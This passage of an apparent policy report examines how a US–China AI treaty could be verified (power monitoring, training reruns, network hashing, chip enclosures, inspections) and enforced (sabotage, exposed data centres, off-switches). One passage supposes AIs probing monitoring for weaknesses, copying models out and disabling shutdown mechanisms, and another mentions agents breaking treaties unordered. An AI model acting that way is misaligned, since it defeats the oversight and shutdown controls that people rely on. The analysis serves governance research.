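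Kimpson tried the opposite approach and trained a program only on permitted work, in this case inference and idling, so that it would flag anything different. A probe clamped to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip recorded 23.4 hours of current. The program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained training, even when the operator mixed training with inference, varied its timing or lowered the chip's power limit. In a continuous test it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, usually within a few seconds.

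A serious weakness of the method is that an operator can spoil the recording of permitted work, which the program uses to set how unusual a signal must be to raise an alarm. When Kimpson added 18 stretches of training, totalling 90 seconds, to 340 stretches of permitted work, the program no longer detected one of the disguised runs at all. It gave no sign of a problem and still recognised undisguised training. Inspectors would have to control exactly what ran on the chips during the recording, so they would need more access at the start in return for less later.

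Kimpson's experiment also used only one chip, far fewer than a data centre has. The model had 168 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model, and the operator did not adapt its disguises to the detector. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for alarms that appeared on many chips together. A sensitive probe could also be used for spying, since attackers can infer the data a processor is handling from its power consumption.

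Even a perfect detector would show only that training had happened, not whether the treaty allowed it. Ansari also warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as their methods converge.

Inspectors could instead make large training runs impractical by limiting how fast chips can communicate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow links could carry text to and from users but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during ordinary training. Inspectors would need physical access to the data centre but would not need to see any code. However, developers are learning to train with less communication, so a limit that is adequate today may not stay adequate for long. Ansari cites models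 of up to 10 billion weights trained across continents over ordinary internet connections, and one project whose sites exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes.

### Rerunning a sample of declared work

Inspectors can check what a chip computed by having the computation repeated. During training, the operator regularly records the model's weights and which data it used. For each record, the operator gives the inspectors a hash, a short string of characters computed from the contents. The hash does not reveal the contents, but the operator cannot later change the record without changing the hash. The inspectors then choose records at random, and a separate cluster reruns those parts of the training and compares the results.

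A fairly small sample can expose widespread lying. If a share p of the records is false, the chance that k random checks find at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 checks give a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator who falsifies 0.1 per cent of its records. If every record covers the same amount of work, a site with a million chips would have to falsify roughly that share to hide a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in one month. Inspectors would need about 32,000 checks to have the same chance of catching a secret post-training run of 10²³ FLOP.

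The calculation assumes that a rerun always exposes a false record, which is not yet the case. The same computation can give slightly different results each time, so inspectors must tolerate small differences, and a cheater can hide information in them. An operator might also invent code and data that pass a partial rerun but are not what it used in training. Baker and colleagues list tests for such forgeries as an unsolved research problem.

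Inspectors do not need to see the data, but the cluster that reruns the work needs access to it. Neither government would send its best models to a machine owned by the other. Harack and colleagues therefore propose a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together, which would run the checks and report only whether the work complied. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls such shared infrastructure "a tall order". It would hold secrets from several countries, making it one of the world's most attractive targets for spies.

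### Recording network traffic

A rerun is convincing only if the operator has handed over all the records. Devices on the network cables could help, because the chips in a large training run constantly exchange data. If they recorded all the traffic between chips, inspectors could check whether the declared work accounted for all of it. Baker and colleagues note that the strongest versions would require new hardware next to the chips.

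Cankaya and colleagues have designed a simpler device for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It hashes everything that enters or leaves and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. A splitter in the optical cable that carries the hashes lets the operator confirm that nothing else is going out. The operator keeps the original data, and inspectors can later ask it to submit any part for checking in a secure facility.

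The device also has to block hidden messages. An operator could encode information in the timing of data packets or in unused parts of their headers, so the device changes the timing and overwrites those parts with random numbers. Both sides help generate the numbers, so neither can choose them. Neither side has to trust a processor made by the other, which avoids one of the hardest problems in this field.

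This design keeps the results of a secret training run from leaving through the monitored cables, but it does not stop the run itself. Someone could still carry a hard drive out of the building or install a hidden radio link, so inspectors would have to guard the building too. Users' requests to a model can also contain hidden messages, which the device cannot remove. Cankaya and colleagues have published a specification, not a working product. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

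### Security features inside chips

The most direct evidence would come from the chip itself. Nvidia's H100 already supports confidential computing, which hides code and data even from the machine's owner. The chip can also produce a signed statement of the software it is running. A developer could use this to prove it had run a required safety test without showing anyone the model.

Nvidia designed these features for cloud computing, where many customers share the same machines, not to stop a government that owns the chips from tampering with them. Ansari reports that confidential computing on existing AI chips did not yet cover jobs that run on many chips at once, as all frontier training does, though Nvidia planned to add this. The H100 also counts its own operations, but the counters exist for debugging, and the chip's owner can access them through its basic software. A secure meter would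 need new chips. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years before enough were in use, or five and a half to eight years in total.

Distrust of the manufacturer may be an even greater obstacle. Beijing would have to believe that an American chip contained no hidden switch, and Washington would have to believe the same of a Huawei chip. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can verify the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. Inspectors could cut open a random sample, but this would expose some of the companies' most valuable designs.

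Ansari argues that the chips do not have to be tamper-proof. A state can open and alter a few chips in a laboratory, but altering thousands would be extremely expensive. A treaty could aim to make tampering leave traces that inspectors would later find, just as the seals used by nuclear inspectors show when they have been tampered with. That standard would not protect against a back door added to every chip at the factory.

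### Enclosures that both sides have checked

Governments could put the chip in a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler processor, which would avoid redesigning the chip. The second processor would monitor the data going in and out, count the operations and produce signed records of the work. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the enclosure would erase its secret keys or disable the chip. Because the second processor does not have to be fast, an older factory could make it under joint supervision, and both countries could read all its code.

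This would reveal less than a human inspector would see and could prove more than a power meter. But one flaw in the design could affect every enclosure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test a version for existing chips in less than two years. Ansari cites the designers' view that early versions might have to compromise on security and that high physical security could take several years. Nobody has yet published how much the enclosures would slow the chips down.

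The six layers may be less independent than they look. Both layers of external devices would need inspectors to prevent tampering at the site, and both would probably need a trusted cluster to analyse what the devices record. A spy who compromised the cluster could weaken both layers at once. The layers that rely on people do not share this weakness, but Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective those layers are.

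### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

When the devices' readings are unclear, people have to visit. The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules for doing this without exposing unrelated secrets. Its Verification Annex provides for "managed access", which means that the host of a challenge inspection may control what the inspectors see. The host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals the treaty covers, and can ask the inspectors to choose a number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. If it withholds full access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the object or building is not part of a violation.

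Much of this would work in a data centre. The host could switch off screens and cover unrelated equipment. Inspectors could then choose racks, count the chips in them, trace the cables and compare serial numbers with the register. A trusted cluster could examine a sample of the code and report only whether it broke a rule, like a chemical test that reports only whether a listed substance is present.

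Timing is a greater problem for AI than for chemicals. Chemicals often leave residues, but an operator can stop a training run and delete its files within minutes. The convention allows up to 108 hours between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their entry to the site. A challenge inspection at a declared data centre would therefore be useful mainly for checking records that tamper-proof devices had already made. At an undeclared site, the chips would be the evidence, and they are much harder to remove in time.

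No member has ever used its right to a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well managed access would work against a host with something to hide. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. This would discourage stalling, but a government might refuse either because it was cheating or because it feared what else inspectors would learn. Iraq, for example, obstructed inspectors at a time when it had no banned weapons.

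### Equal access to an open and a closed country

The same inspection can reveal much more about one country than another. Coe and Vaynman compare a state with a free press and privately owned facilities to one that controls the press and lets the military run the relevant sites. Inspectors would learn little new in the open state, but in the closed state they might also learn about corruption, the condition of the economy or disagreements within the armed forces.

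The closed state also has less to gain, because it already learns a great deal from its rival's newspapers, courts and company reports. The open state has few such sources about the closed one. Coe and Vaynman find that this difference is why the United States favoured cooperative inspection during the Cold War and the Soviet Union resisted it. Between the United States and China, equal access would probably give the United States more new information about the Chinese state than it would give China about the American one. But the United States has more to lose from leaked technology.

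Hashes, sealed enclosures and trusted clusters address the American worry much better than the Chinese one. They can hide weights and code from an inspector, but not the location of a military data centre or the fact that foreigners are questioning its staff. Beijing might therefore find a treaty easier to accept if it relied mainly on devices and kept visits and interviews to a minimum, but that would mean giving up some of the methods available soonest.

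A closed government can change its mind about how dangerous inspections are. Before the INF Treaty, Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were resisting inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence, and that inspections would embarrass the military without weakening the country. The Soviet Union then accepted intrusive inspections it had long opposed. Chinese leaders could come to a similar view about inspections of civilian data centres, but probably not about inspections of any site they considered important to the Party's own security.

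### What is ready now

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware measures on a scale from deployable to speculative. The table gives the ratings most relevant to checking how known chips are used, and the main obstacle to using each method against a determined state.

| Method | Ansari's rating | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | Deployable | Inspectors cannot watch every site all the time |
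| Power monitoring | Deployable for rough checks | Other heavy computing can look like training |
| Checking a chip's location by signal delay | Near-term | A thief could extract the chip's secret key |
| Confidential computing | Needs research | It must cover whole clusters and resist physical attack |
| Rerunning training | Needs research | It needs a trusted cluster and tests for forged records |
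| Operation meters in chips | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Sealed enclosures | Needs research | High physical security could take years |
| Joint approval of each run by several governments | Speculative | No prototype or agreed procedure |

The measures a treaty most needs are generally the least developed. Harack and colleagues agree that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but think states could do so after about five years of serious effort. They are more hopeful than Ansari because they rely less on new chips, and they estimate that engineers could design, build and install some external devices within months. Miles Brundage is an author of both this report and the one by Baker and colleagues, so the two forecasts are not fully independent. Neither report describes a system that inspectors have used in a working data centre, and the 2026 results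 on power monitoring come from laboratories.

A treaty signed now would have to begin with visits, cameras, power meters, staff interviews and whistleblower programmes. These could show that declared chips were still in place and might expose a large, careless violation, but they could not account for 99.9 per cent of the work at a site with a million chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that greater access can often make up for missing technology. For the next few years, governments that wanted stronger proof would mostly have to rely on such access, which also exposes more secrets.

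*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using American export controls to test some of these tools, including remote video inspections and location checks based on signal delay. The United States would benefit immediately from better enforcement, and engineers would learn how the tools perform outside a laboratory. But export controls let the United States check chips in other countries without opening its own data centres, so the trials would give no indication of whether American companies would accept a Chinese-approved device on their network cables.

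## What happens after a violation

No authority can force the United States or China to comply with a treaty in the way that courts and officials can make a company pay for breaking a contract, by seizing its property if necessary. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled against the United States in a case brought by Nicaragua, and the United States vetoed a United Nations Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. China rejected a 2016 arbitration ruling on its claims in the South China Sea. Because both countries can veto Security Council resolutions, the council could not punish either of them for breaking an AI treaty. A party that discovered a breach would have to respond itself, perhaps with allies.

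A useful response has to come before the violator has secured its advantage, and it should restore the injured party to roughly its earlier position. The violator also has to believe in advance that the injured party would carry it out. Mild responses are easy to believe in but seldom undo the damage, while severe ones might undo it but would hurt the injured party so much that a violator may doubt the threat.

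### Consultation, suspension and sanctions

Many violations would be less serious than a breakout. A company might exceed a training limit without its government's knowledge, or an inspector might misread a log. The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues wrote for MIRI therefore provides for reports and explanations before inspections. A government that finds an unauthorised training run on its own territory must stop the run and report it. A party that suspects another can demand an explanation, which the accused must acknowledge within 36 hours and answer within five days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the agreement's council can order a challenge inspection, and the host then has 24 hours to open the site.

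The full procedure could take six days even if the council decided at once. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need half that time to reach the draft's ceiling for a training run. A site with 1,000 chips would need about a month, so inspectors might still catch the run in progress. Consultation is suitable for resolving misunderstandings, but it gives a deliberate violator time to finish the run and delete the files.

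An injured party could also suspend benefits by withholding chips, safety research or access to its own data centres. The law of treaties allows this after a serious breach, and a government could do it within hours. The threat is believable because carrying it out would do the injured party little harm, but suspension hurts only a violator that values the benefits. Closing data centres to inspectors could even help the violator if it closed its own data centres in return.

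Sanctions work slowly, and their record against determined governments is mixed. As Scher and colleagues recount, the Security Council sanctioned Iran several times and lifted most of the sanctions after Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and continued its nuclear programme despite the sanctions that followed. China and the United States have far larger economies than either country, and their trading partners would lose a lot of money by cutting them off.

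An embargo on chips is better targeted, but it leaves the violator with the chips it already has. If the violator's stock would otherwise have doubled in a year, a year of embargo would leave it with half the chips it expected. Under the square-root rule in Gan's model, its research would then run at 71 per cent of the expected speed, which would slow a breakout but not stop it. The threat is also one-sided, since American developers do not depend on Chinese chips. The United States already restricts sales to China, so it would have little left to withhold unless the treaty had relaxed those controls. Relaxing them would benefit China and give it something to lose by cheating.

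### Restarting development

The injured party could resume its own AI development, which requires neither an attack nor anyone's permission. In Gan's model, the threat of doing so sustains a pause, but it is credible only while the injured party would do better by racing than by waiting.

Restarting protects a leader better than a follower. A leader six months ahead keeps its lead if it discovers the follower's breach early enough. If the leader cheats and the follower takes four months to notice, the follower restarts about ten months behind, with fewer chips. Restarting lets the follower compete again but doesn't restore its old position.

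MIRI's draft does not offer this remedy. According to Scher and colleagues, a state that wanted to withdraw would have to give 12 months' notice. In that time it would have to either transfer its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to council-approved recipients abroad or make them permanently unusable. An American government that caught China in a breakout would have to stop the Chinese project and could not lawfully restart its own.

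The rule makes sense if superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it, because a second project would only add to the danger. A government that feared defeat more than losing control of AI would probably ignore the rule. It is hard to imagine the United States giving up most of the world's AI compute because it wanted to leave a treaty that its rival had already broken.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

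In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang gave the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to a form of deterrence in which rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI with preventive sabotage. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in return.

The proposal considers a state watching a rival approach superintelligence. The state has reason to intervene whether or not the rival can control the system, since the rival may dominate everyone else if it keeps control and would put everyone in danger if it loses it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also consider such projects relatively easy to sabotage. A government that expects sabotage should see little point in trying for dominance. They argue that this already describes relations between the leading AI powers, without any treaty.

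Their ladder of responses begins with espionage, to learn what the rival is building. Insiders or hackers might then secretly spoil a training run. If secret methods failed, a state could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and then bomb the building. At the top of the ladder, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

Sabotage can set a violator back at once by ruining a training run, which sanctions cannot do. The setback is smaller if the violator has already hidden a copy of the model's weights elsewhere, because it then loses time and hardware but keeps what it learned.

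According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, critics at the research organisations MIRI, RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy have three main worries. Rivals may not be able to see what a project is doing, they may disagree about what should trigger sabotage, and sabotage may lead to war.

Hidden and hardened sites make observation even harder. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that burying a leading data centre would add years and great expense to its construction, and that rivals could sabotage it before it was finished. This is a good answer for a site with hundreds of thousands of chips, but a much weaker one for a covert project with 10,000, which might fit in an ordinary building that nobody suspects.

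The trigger for a response is harder to settle, because a company selling chatbots can move towards superintelligence in small steps on the same chips. A state that acts early may attack an ordinary business, but if it waits for proof, it may be too late. The proposal says governments should make their thresholds and escalating responses clear beforehand. But a public threshold deters a state only if that state knows when it is about to cross it and believes its rival can tell. If two governments agreed on both points, they would already have settled much of what a treaty would need to cover.

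To limit escalation, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose building large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Distance does not remove the temptation to strike first. *To MAIM or not to MAIM*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the race strengthens that temptation and calls MAIM unrealistic. It proposes borrowing from cybersecurity and making systems harder to take out. That would conflict with MAIM, since a data centre that can survive a surprise attack can also survive the sabotage meant to stop a breakout.

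Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, count MAIM as a form of arms control, although no party to it has agreed to anything. They add that MAIM has no equivalent of the INF Treaty's neutron detectors for showing that an AI system is about to become dangerous. Those detectors could tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside.

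A treaty could partly fill that gap with a compute limit in FLOP, a list of declared sites and a duty to explain suspicious activity. Without agreed limits, each government would choose its own trigger for sabotage and learn the other's only after being sabotaged. MAIM would give the treaty a consequence for cheating, so it is better as a support for a treaty than as a replacement. Sabotage would still matter if the treaty collapsed, or against a country that never joined.

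### Force under the MIRI draft

Article XII of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets any party take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that a state or company is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement. These actions include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The draft justifies them by the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, and it extends that right to pre-emptive action.

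Several conditions are meant to keep such an action limited. It must be necessary and proportionate, and except in an emergency the party must first try milder measures such as sanctions or visa bans. The party may not use the article to annex territory or overthrow a government. As soon as security permits, it must publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The other parties promise not to treat the action as aggression or retaliate for it.

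That last promise would be the hardest to keep. The state expected to keep it would have either already broken the treaty or been attacked over a false accusation, and in either case it would have little reason to stay calm.

The draft's requirement to gather chips into declared sites also makes it easier to use force. Scher and colleagues note that consolidated chips are easier to monitor and disable. The country with fewer sites would be easier to disarm.

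The precedents cited for sabotage or military strikes involve weaker countries. Iraq was bombed in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy Iranian centrifuges around 2010. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear facilities, and the United States followed nine days later. Neither Iraq nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons. When the United States accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty, it left the treaty in 2019 and did not bomb the missiles. Of these cases, that one most resembles a breach between the United States and China, and it suggests that an open attack would be the least believable response.

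The parties are also unequal in their ability to threaten force. The article gives the United Kingdom the same right to act as the United States, but a British threat to disable data centres deep inside China would be much less credible.

### Data centres as hostages

Plan A tries to make the threat of force credible by making force less deadly. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which introduces an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada. Each country could then destroy the other's data centres without bloodshed and, the planners hope, without starting a world war.

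Forethought calls the arrangement Mutually Assured Compute Destruction, or MACD. Each country's chips would be within the rival's reach and would need regular encrypted messages from the rival to keep running. If China found that the United States had broken the deal, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the American data centres, and the United States could do the same to China. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* calls this a version of MAIM. The main difference is that each country has agreed in advance to leave its data centres exposed.

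One of Forethought's concerns is that, with as much compute as Plan A allows by the late 2030s, AI might improve itself so fast that a response within days would be too late. The violator could use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring, copy its models to a safe place, and secretly disable the shutdown mechanism. It could also fly in troops to defend its data centres, so Forethought suggests keeping each country's forces away from the country that hosts its data centres.

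Forethought's greatest doubt is whether a country would be willing to attack a cheater's data centres. In nuclear deterrence, China does not attack the United States because the United States would strike back. By the same logic, if the United States cheated, China might leave American data centres alone because the United States would destroy China's in return. Forethought points out that Plan A depends on China being willing to attack anyway.

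The rival would have to destroy the violator's factories and robots as well as its data centres, because otherwise the violator could soon replace its chips. By then, factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy. Forethought notes that Nvidia had enough influence in Washington to get export controls on its chips removed, and expects far greater pressure against destruction on this scale. Even if a president who feared uncontrolled AI signed the deal, a successor who did not share that fear might refuse to carry out the threat.

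One possible fix would take the decision away from people. Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, with no human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but it would make mistakes far more costly. If each side's system had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one in ten years would be

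1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

or 18 per cent. Few governments would stake most of their economy on those odds.

Friedman thinks the exposed data centres could themselves cause a crisis. Nuclear deterrence is stable partly because some weapons would survive a first strike, but these data centres would not. Each government might therefore feel pressure to attack or seize the other's before losing its own, especially during a false alarm. He adds that the plan takes the cooperation of Canada and Mongolia for granted, although both would have to agree to host targets for a foreign power and could change their minds.

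A third AI power would make it even harder to respond to a violation. If Europe caught up and placed some data centres within American reach and the rest within Chinese reach, the United States could not stop a European breakout alone. Forethought warns that the United States would have to trust China to destroy the rest, even though China might be helping Europe.

### Switches that any party could use

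Turning chips off is less drastic than blowing them up. Scher and colleagues mention two ways to do it, though their draft requires neither. American and Chinese officials could install switches inside large clusters that let either country permanently shut off the other's clusters. Or every new chip could have a lock that needs renewed approval from several parties, any of which could disable the chip by refusing.

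A lock of this kind could stop the chips without destroying anything and let them start again once inspectors had cleared the site. A false alarm might then delay work by only days, so the injured party would have much less reason to hesitate, and the accused less reason to retaliate.

Under shared control, a government could shut down a rival's hospitals and banks along with its laboratories, or threaten to during a trade dispute. The risk depends heavily on how many parties are needed to stop the chips. If five states hold switches and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of using its switch wrongly in a given year, the chance of a wrongful shutdown that year is about 23 per cent when one switch is enough, and about 0.1 per cent when three are needed.

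| States needed to stop the chips | Chance of a wrongful shutdown in a year |
|---|---|
| Any one of five | 22.6% |
| Any two of five | 2.3% |
| All five | Less than 0.0001% |

Requiring two of the five switch holders to act together would prevent most mistakes, but an injured state would need an ally. Requiring all five would make mistakes almost impossible, but it would give the accused state a veto if it held a switch.

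The locks would also face the same doubts about tampering and hidden functions as other security features in chips. A covert project would use chips without them, so locks could restrain only declared data centres.

### When the accused has a vote

The council in MIRI's draft would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could act only by consensus. It would need consensus for a challenge inspection as well as for a finding of breach, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Even when both agreed to an inspection, the host would have to approve the inspectors.

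Without a finding, the council could not order the accused to give up chips or accept closer monitoring, so the draft's procedure would work only if the accused was innocent, cooperated or gave way out of embarrassment. This is a serious flaw in an agreement designed to work with little trust between its main members.

The veto would not block action under Article XII, however, because a party needs only credible evidence to take a Protective Action, and it judges the evidence itself. The council reviews the action later, but the state that attacked could veto any finding that it had gone too far. Each power could therefore block findings that it had cheated or had attacked without cause. The draft would provide few steps between a question that the accused could dismiss and an attack that nobody had authorised.

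Plan A has no council of this kind and leaves each country to regulate its own companies. That works for a breach by a company whose government wants to stop it. When the government itself is the violator, the plan has no response milder than threatening to destroy its compute. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that each side can destroy the other's compute only if it is willing to lose its own, which makes the threat poorly suited to violations smaller than a breakout.

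Negotiators could remove the veto by excluding the accused from voting, but with only two members this would let the accuser decide alone. They could also add members, though the two powers might then fear a hostile majority. The dispute over vetoes in the 1946 Baruch Plan for atomic energy shows how hard it is to persuade a great power to give one up.

Changing what happens when members disagree is more promising. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused votes. An AI treaty could likewise let inspections go ahead by default, so that the accused country could dispute the findings but not block the inspection. It could also limit the number of inspections to discourage abuse. MIRI's draft allows no more than 20 a year in any one country.

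The same approach could apply to mild penalties. If a host refused to admit inspectors, for example, the other side could immediately suspend chip sales or pause the host's declared clusters until the inspectors got in. Neither power would have to vote against itself, and the injured party would have a response stronger than a diplomatic complaint but milder than an air strike.

### Comparing the remedies

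| Response | Would it come in time? | Would it restore the injured party's position? | Is the threat believable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | For misunderstandings and slow violations | Only if the violator cooperates | Yes |
| Suspending benefits | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| Sanctions and chip embargoes | Usually too slow | No, but they limit further growth | Partly |
| Restarting development | If detection is early | For a leader more than a follower | If racing is better than waiting |
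| Sabotage | If the site is known | Largely, unless copies survive | More so when covert |
| Open force | Possibly within days | Largely, at the risk of war | Hardly, between nuclear powers |
| Destroying exposed data centres | Perhaps not, late in Plan A | It depends on who cheated | Doubtful |
| Reversible off-switch | Yes, at declared sites | It stops further gains | Fairly, if the switch works |

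A reversible off-switch combined with the freedom to restart comes closest to meeting all three tests, but it still needs hardware that both sides can trust. Until that hardware exists, the most credible serious response is to resume development, which depends on finding the breach early.

### Penalties when one side has more to lose

Equal penalties raise the same difficulty as equal cuts. In the earlier example of 75 units against 15, a penalty of 15 units would take a fifth of the leader's compute and all of the follower's.

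Destroying exposed data centres would also affect the two countries unequally, because by Forethought's figures the surviving reserves would restore the ten-to-one American lead in compute. Punishment would therefore worsen China's relative position and improve that of the United States, whichever country had broken the treaty. This makes the American threat easier to believe, even though both countries have the same right to punish a breach.

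Penalties also deter unequally when one country is harder to inspect. A penalty deters a rational cheater only if

chance of detection × penalty ≥ gain from cheating

Suppose cheating is worth 10 to either country. If inspectors would catch one country 80 per cent of the time, a penalty of 12.5 is enough to deter it. If they would catch the other only 40 per cent of the time, the penalty has to be 25. A single penalty of 12.5 would look equal but deter only the more open country. A penalty of 25 for both would deter both but double the harm from a mistaken finding.

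A treaty could instead try to cancel the violator's gains. If one country secretly trained models for three months, the other could train for three months while the violator waited under inspection. The penalty would then depend on the breach rather than on the size of either country's economy. Setting it would require a fairly accurate estimate of what the violator had achieved. Each breach would also leave both countries with more advanced AI than the treaty was meant to allow, so MIRI's researchers would presumably reject this remedy. A government whose main fear was falling behind might prefer it to every other remedy in the table.

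## Whether the promises would last

A penalty deters a government from cheating only while that government expects to lose by cheating, and this expectation can change after the treaty is signed. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, described this as a commitment problem, in which an agreement that is good for both sides today fails because one side may later gain by breaking it. This can happen even when both sides fully understand each other's aims and want to avoid war, because no authority above them can enforce the agreement.

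### How a shift in power undoes a bargain

In an illustrative version of Fearon's model, states A and B divide something worth 1 a year. Each year counts for nine-tenths as much as the one before, so the whole future is worth 10. The winner of a war would take everything. Today each state has an even chance of winning, and B would lose 2 from the fighting itself, whoever won. Next year A's chance will rise to 70 per cent and stay there.

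From next year, A can demand 0.9 a year, because B would do no better by fighting. B can therefore expect at most 1 this year and 0.1 in each later year, worth 1.9 altogether. By attacking now it can expect half of 10, minus 2, which is 3. B attacks, although a permanent equal split would have given each state 5. In general, B attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, c is B's cost of war, and δ is how much next year counts relative to this one. A cannot prevent war by promising to keep the equal split, because B knows that A will gain by breaking the promise.

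A treaty with a common ceiling would create such a shift on purpose. If China's compute could grow from 15 units to 75, Washington would be in B's position and have to believe that a much stronger China would not demand new terms. The gain from cheating could also grow. Under Plan A, the stock of chips would rise, making a breakout faster every year. In Gan's main example, cooperation stops being worthwhile after about 19 months.

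Fearon compares the worst case to two gunslingers. Both would rather live in peace than duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings cannot build trust between them, because the victim of the first betrayal cannot retaliate. Fearon doubts that real governments often face a choice this stark. European leaders did not reason this way even in July 1914, when they greatly overrated the advantage of striking first. He thinks first-strike advantages usually make war more likely by leaving fewer bargains that both sides would keep. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes a more pessimistic view of superintelligence. It argues that the commitment problem adds to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state builds it.

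### Three reasons to doubt a promise

A government may doubt what its rival intends now. In November 2026, American officials complained that China had not fully kept its 2025 promises to buy farm products and loosen its controls on rare earths (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit*, 2026). Inspection helps most with this kind of distrust, because it lets a government judge its rival by evidence of conduct instead of guessing at motives.

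A state may also be unsure what its rival's next government will want. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call this the type shift problem and note that the goals of a leader who stays in office can change too, especially as dominance comes within reach. The American presidency has changed hands three times since Xi Jinping came to power in 2012. China's leadership has been steadier, but its succession has no fixed date or public contest, so Washington cannot tell who would inherit the treaty.

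Finally, a government may intend to comply but fail to control its own companies and agencies, and its rival may not believe that the breach was unintended. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. AI agents could make a government's intent even harder to judge. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) warn of "henchmen", agents that break a treaty for their government's benefit without being ordered to. Outsiders could not tell whether the government had ordered the breach and might assume that it had.

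### The Baruch Plan and the order of steps

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for atomic energy. An international authority would own or control every dangerous nuclear activity. Once that system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had. No state could veto the punishment of a violator.

The Soviet Union, which had no bomb, wanted the opposite order. Its delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and he insisted on keeping the veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

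Whether inspection or disarmament came first, one side would have been exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up independent nuclear work while the United States still had its bombs and could decide to keep them. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. An AI treaty could stall in the same way if Washington wanted Chinese data centres open to inspectors before it relaxed chip export controls, and Beijing wanted the chips first. China already makes a version of Gromyko's argument about nuclear weapons. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that China has long held that the United States and Russia must cut their much larger arsenals before it accepts limits.

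### Three treaties that ended

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences so that each superpower remained vulnerable to retaliation. It had no end date, but a party could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, citing the threat of missile attack by terrorists and hostile smaller states, and the United States left in June 2002, although Russia had not broken the treaty. The Senate had approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2, but Bush withdrew without seeking its approval, and a court dismissed a lawsuit by members of Congress challenging the withdrawal.

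The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Its inspections ended in 2001, as the text provided, but the ban continued. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the dispute was still unresolved when the United States left the treaty in 2019. American officials also objected that the treaty did not bind China, which had many missiles in the same range. An AI treaty would need inspections that last as long as its limits, and a way to bring in countries that catch up later.

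New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each, and provided for on-site inspections. In 2021 the two governments used the only extension it allowed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on schedule on 5 February 2026.

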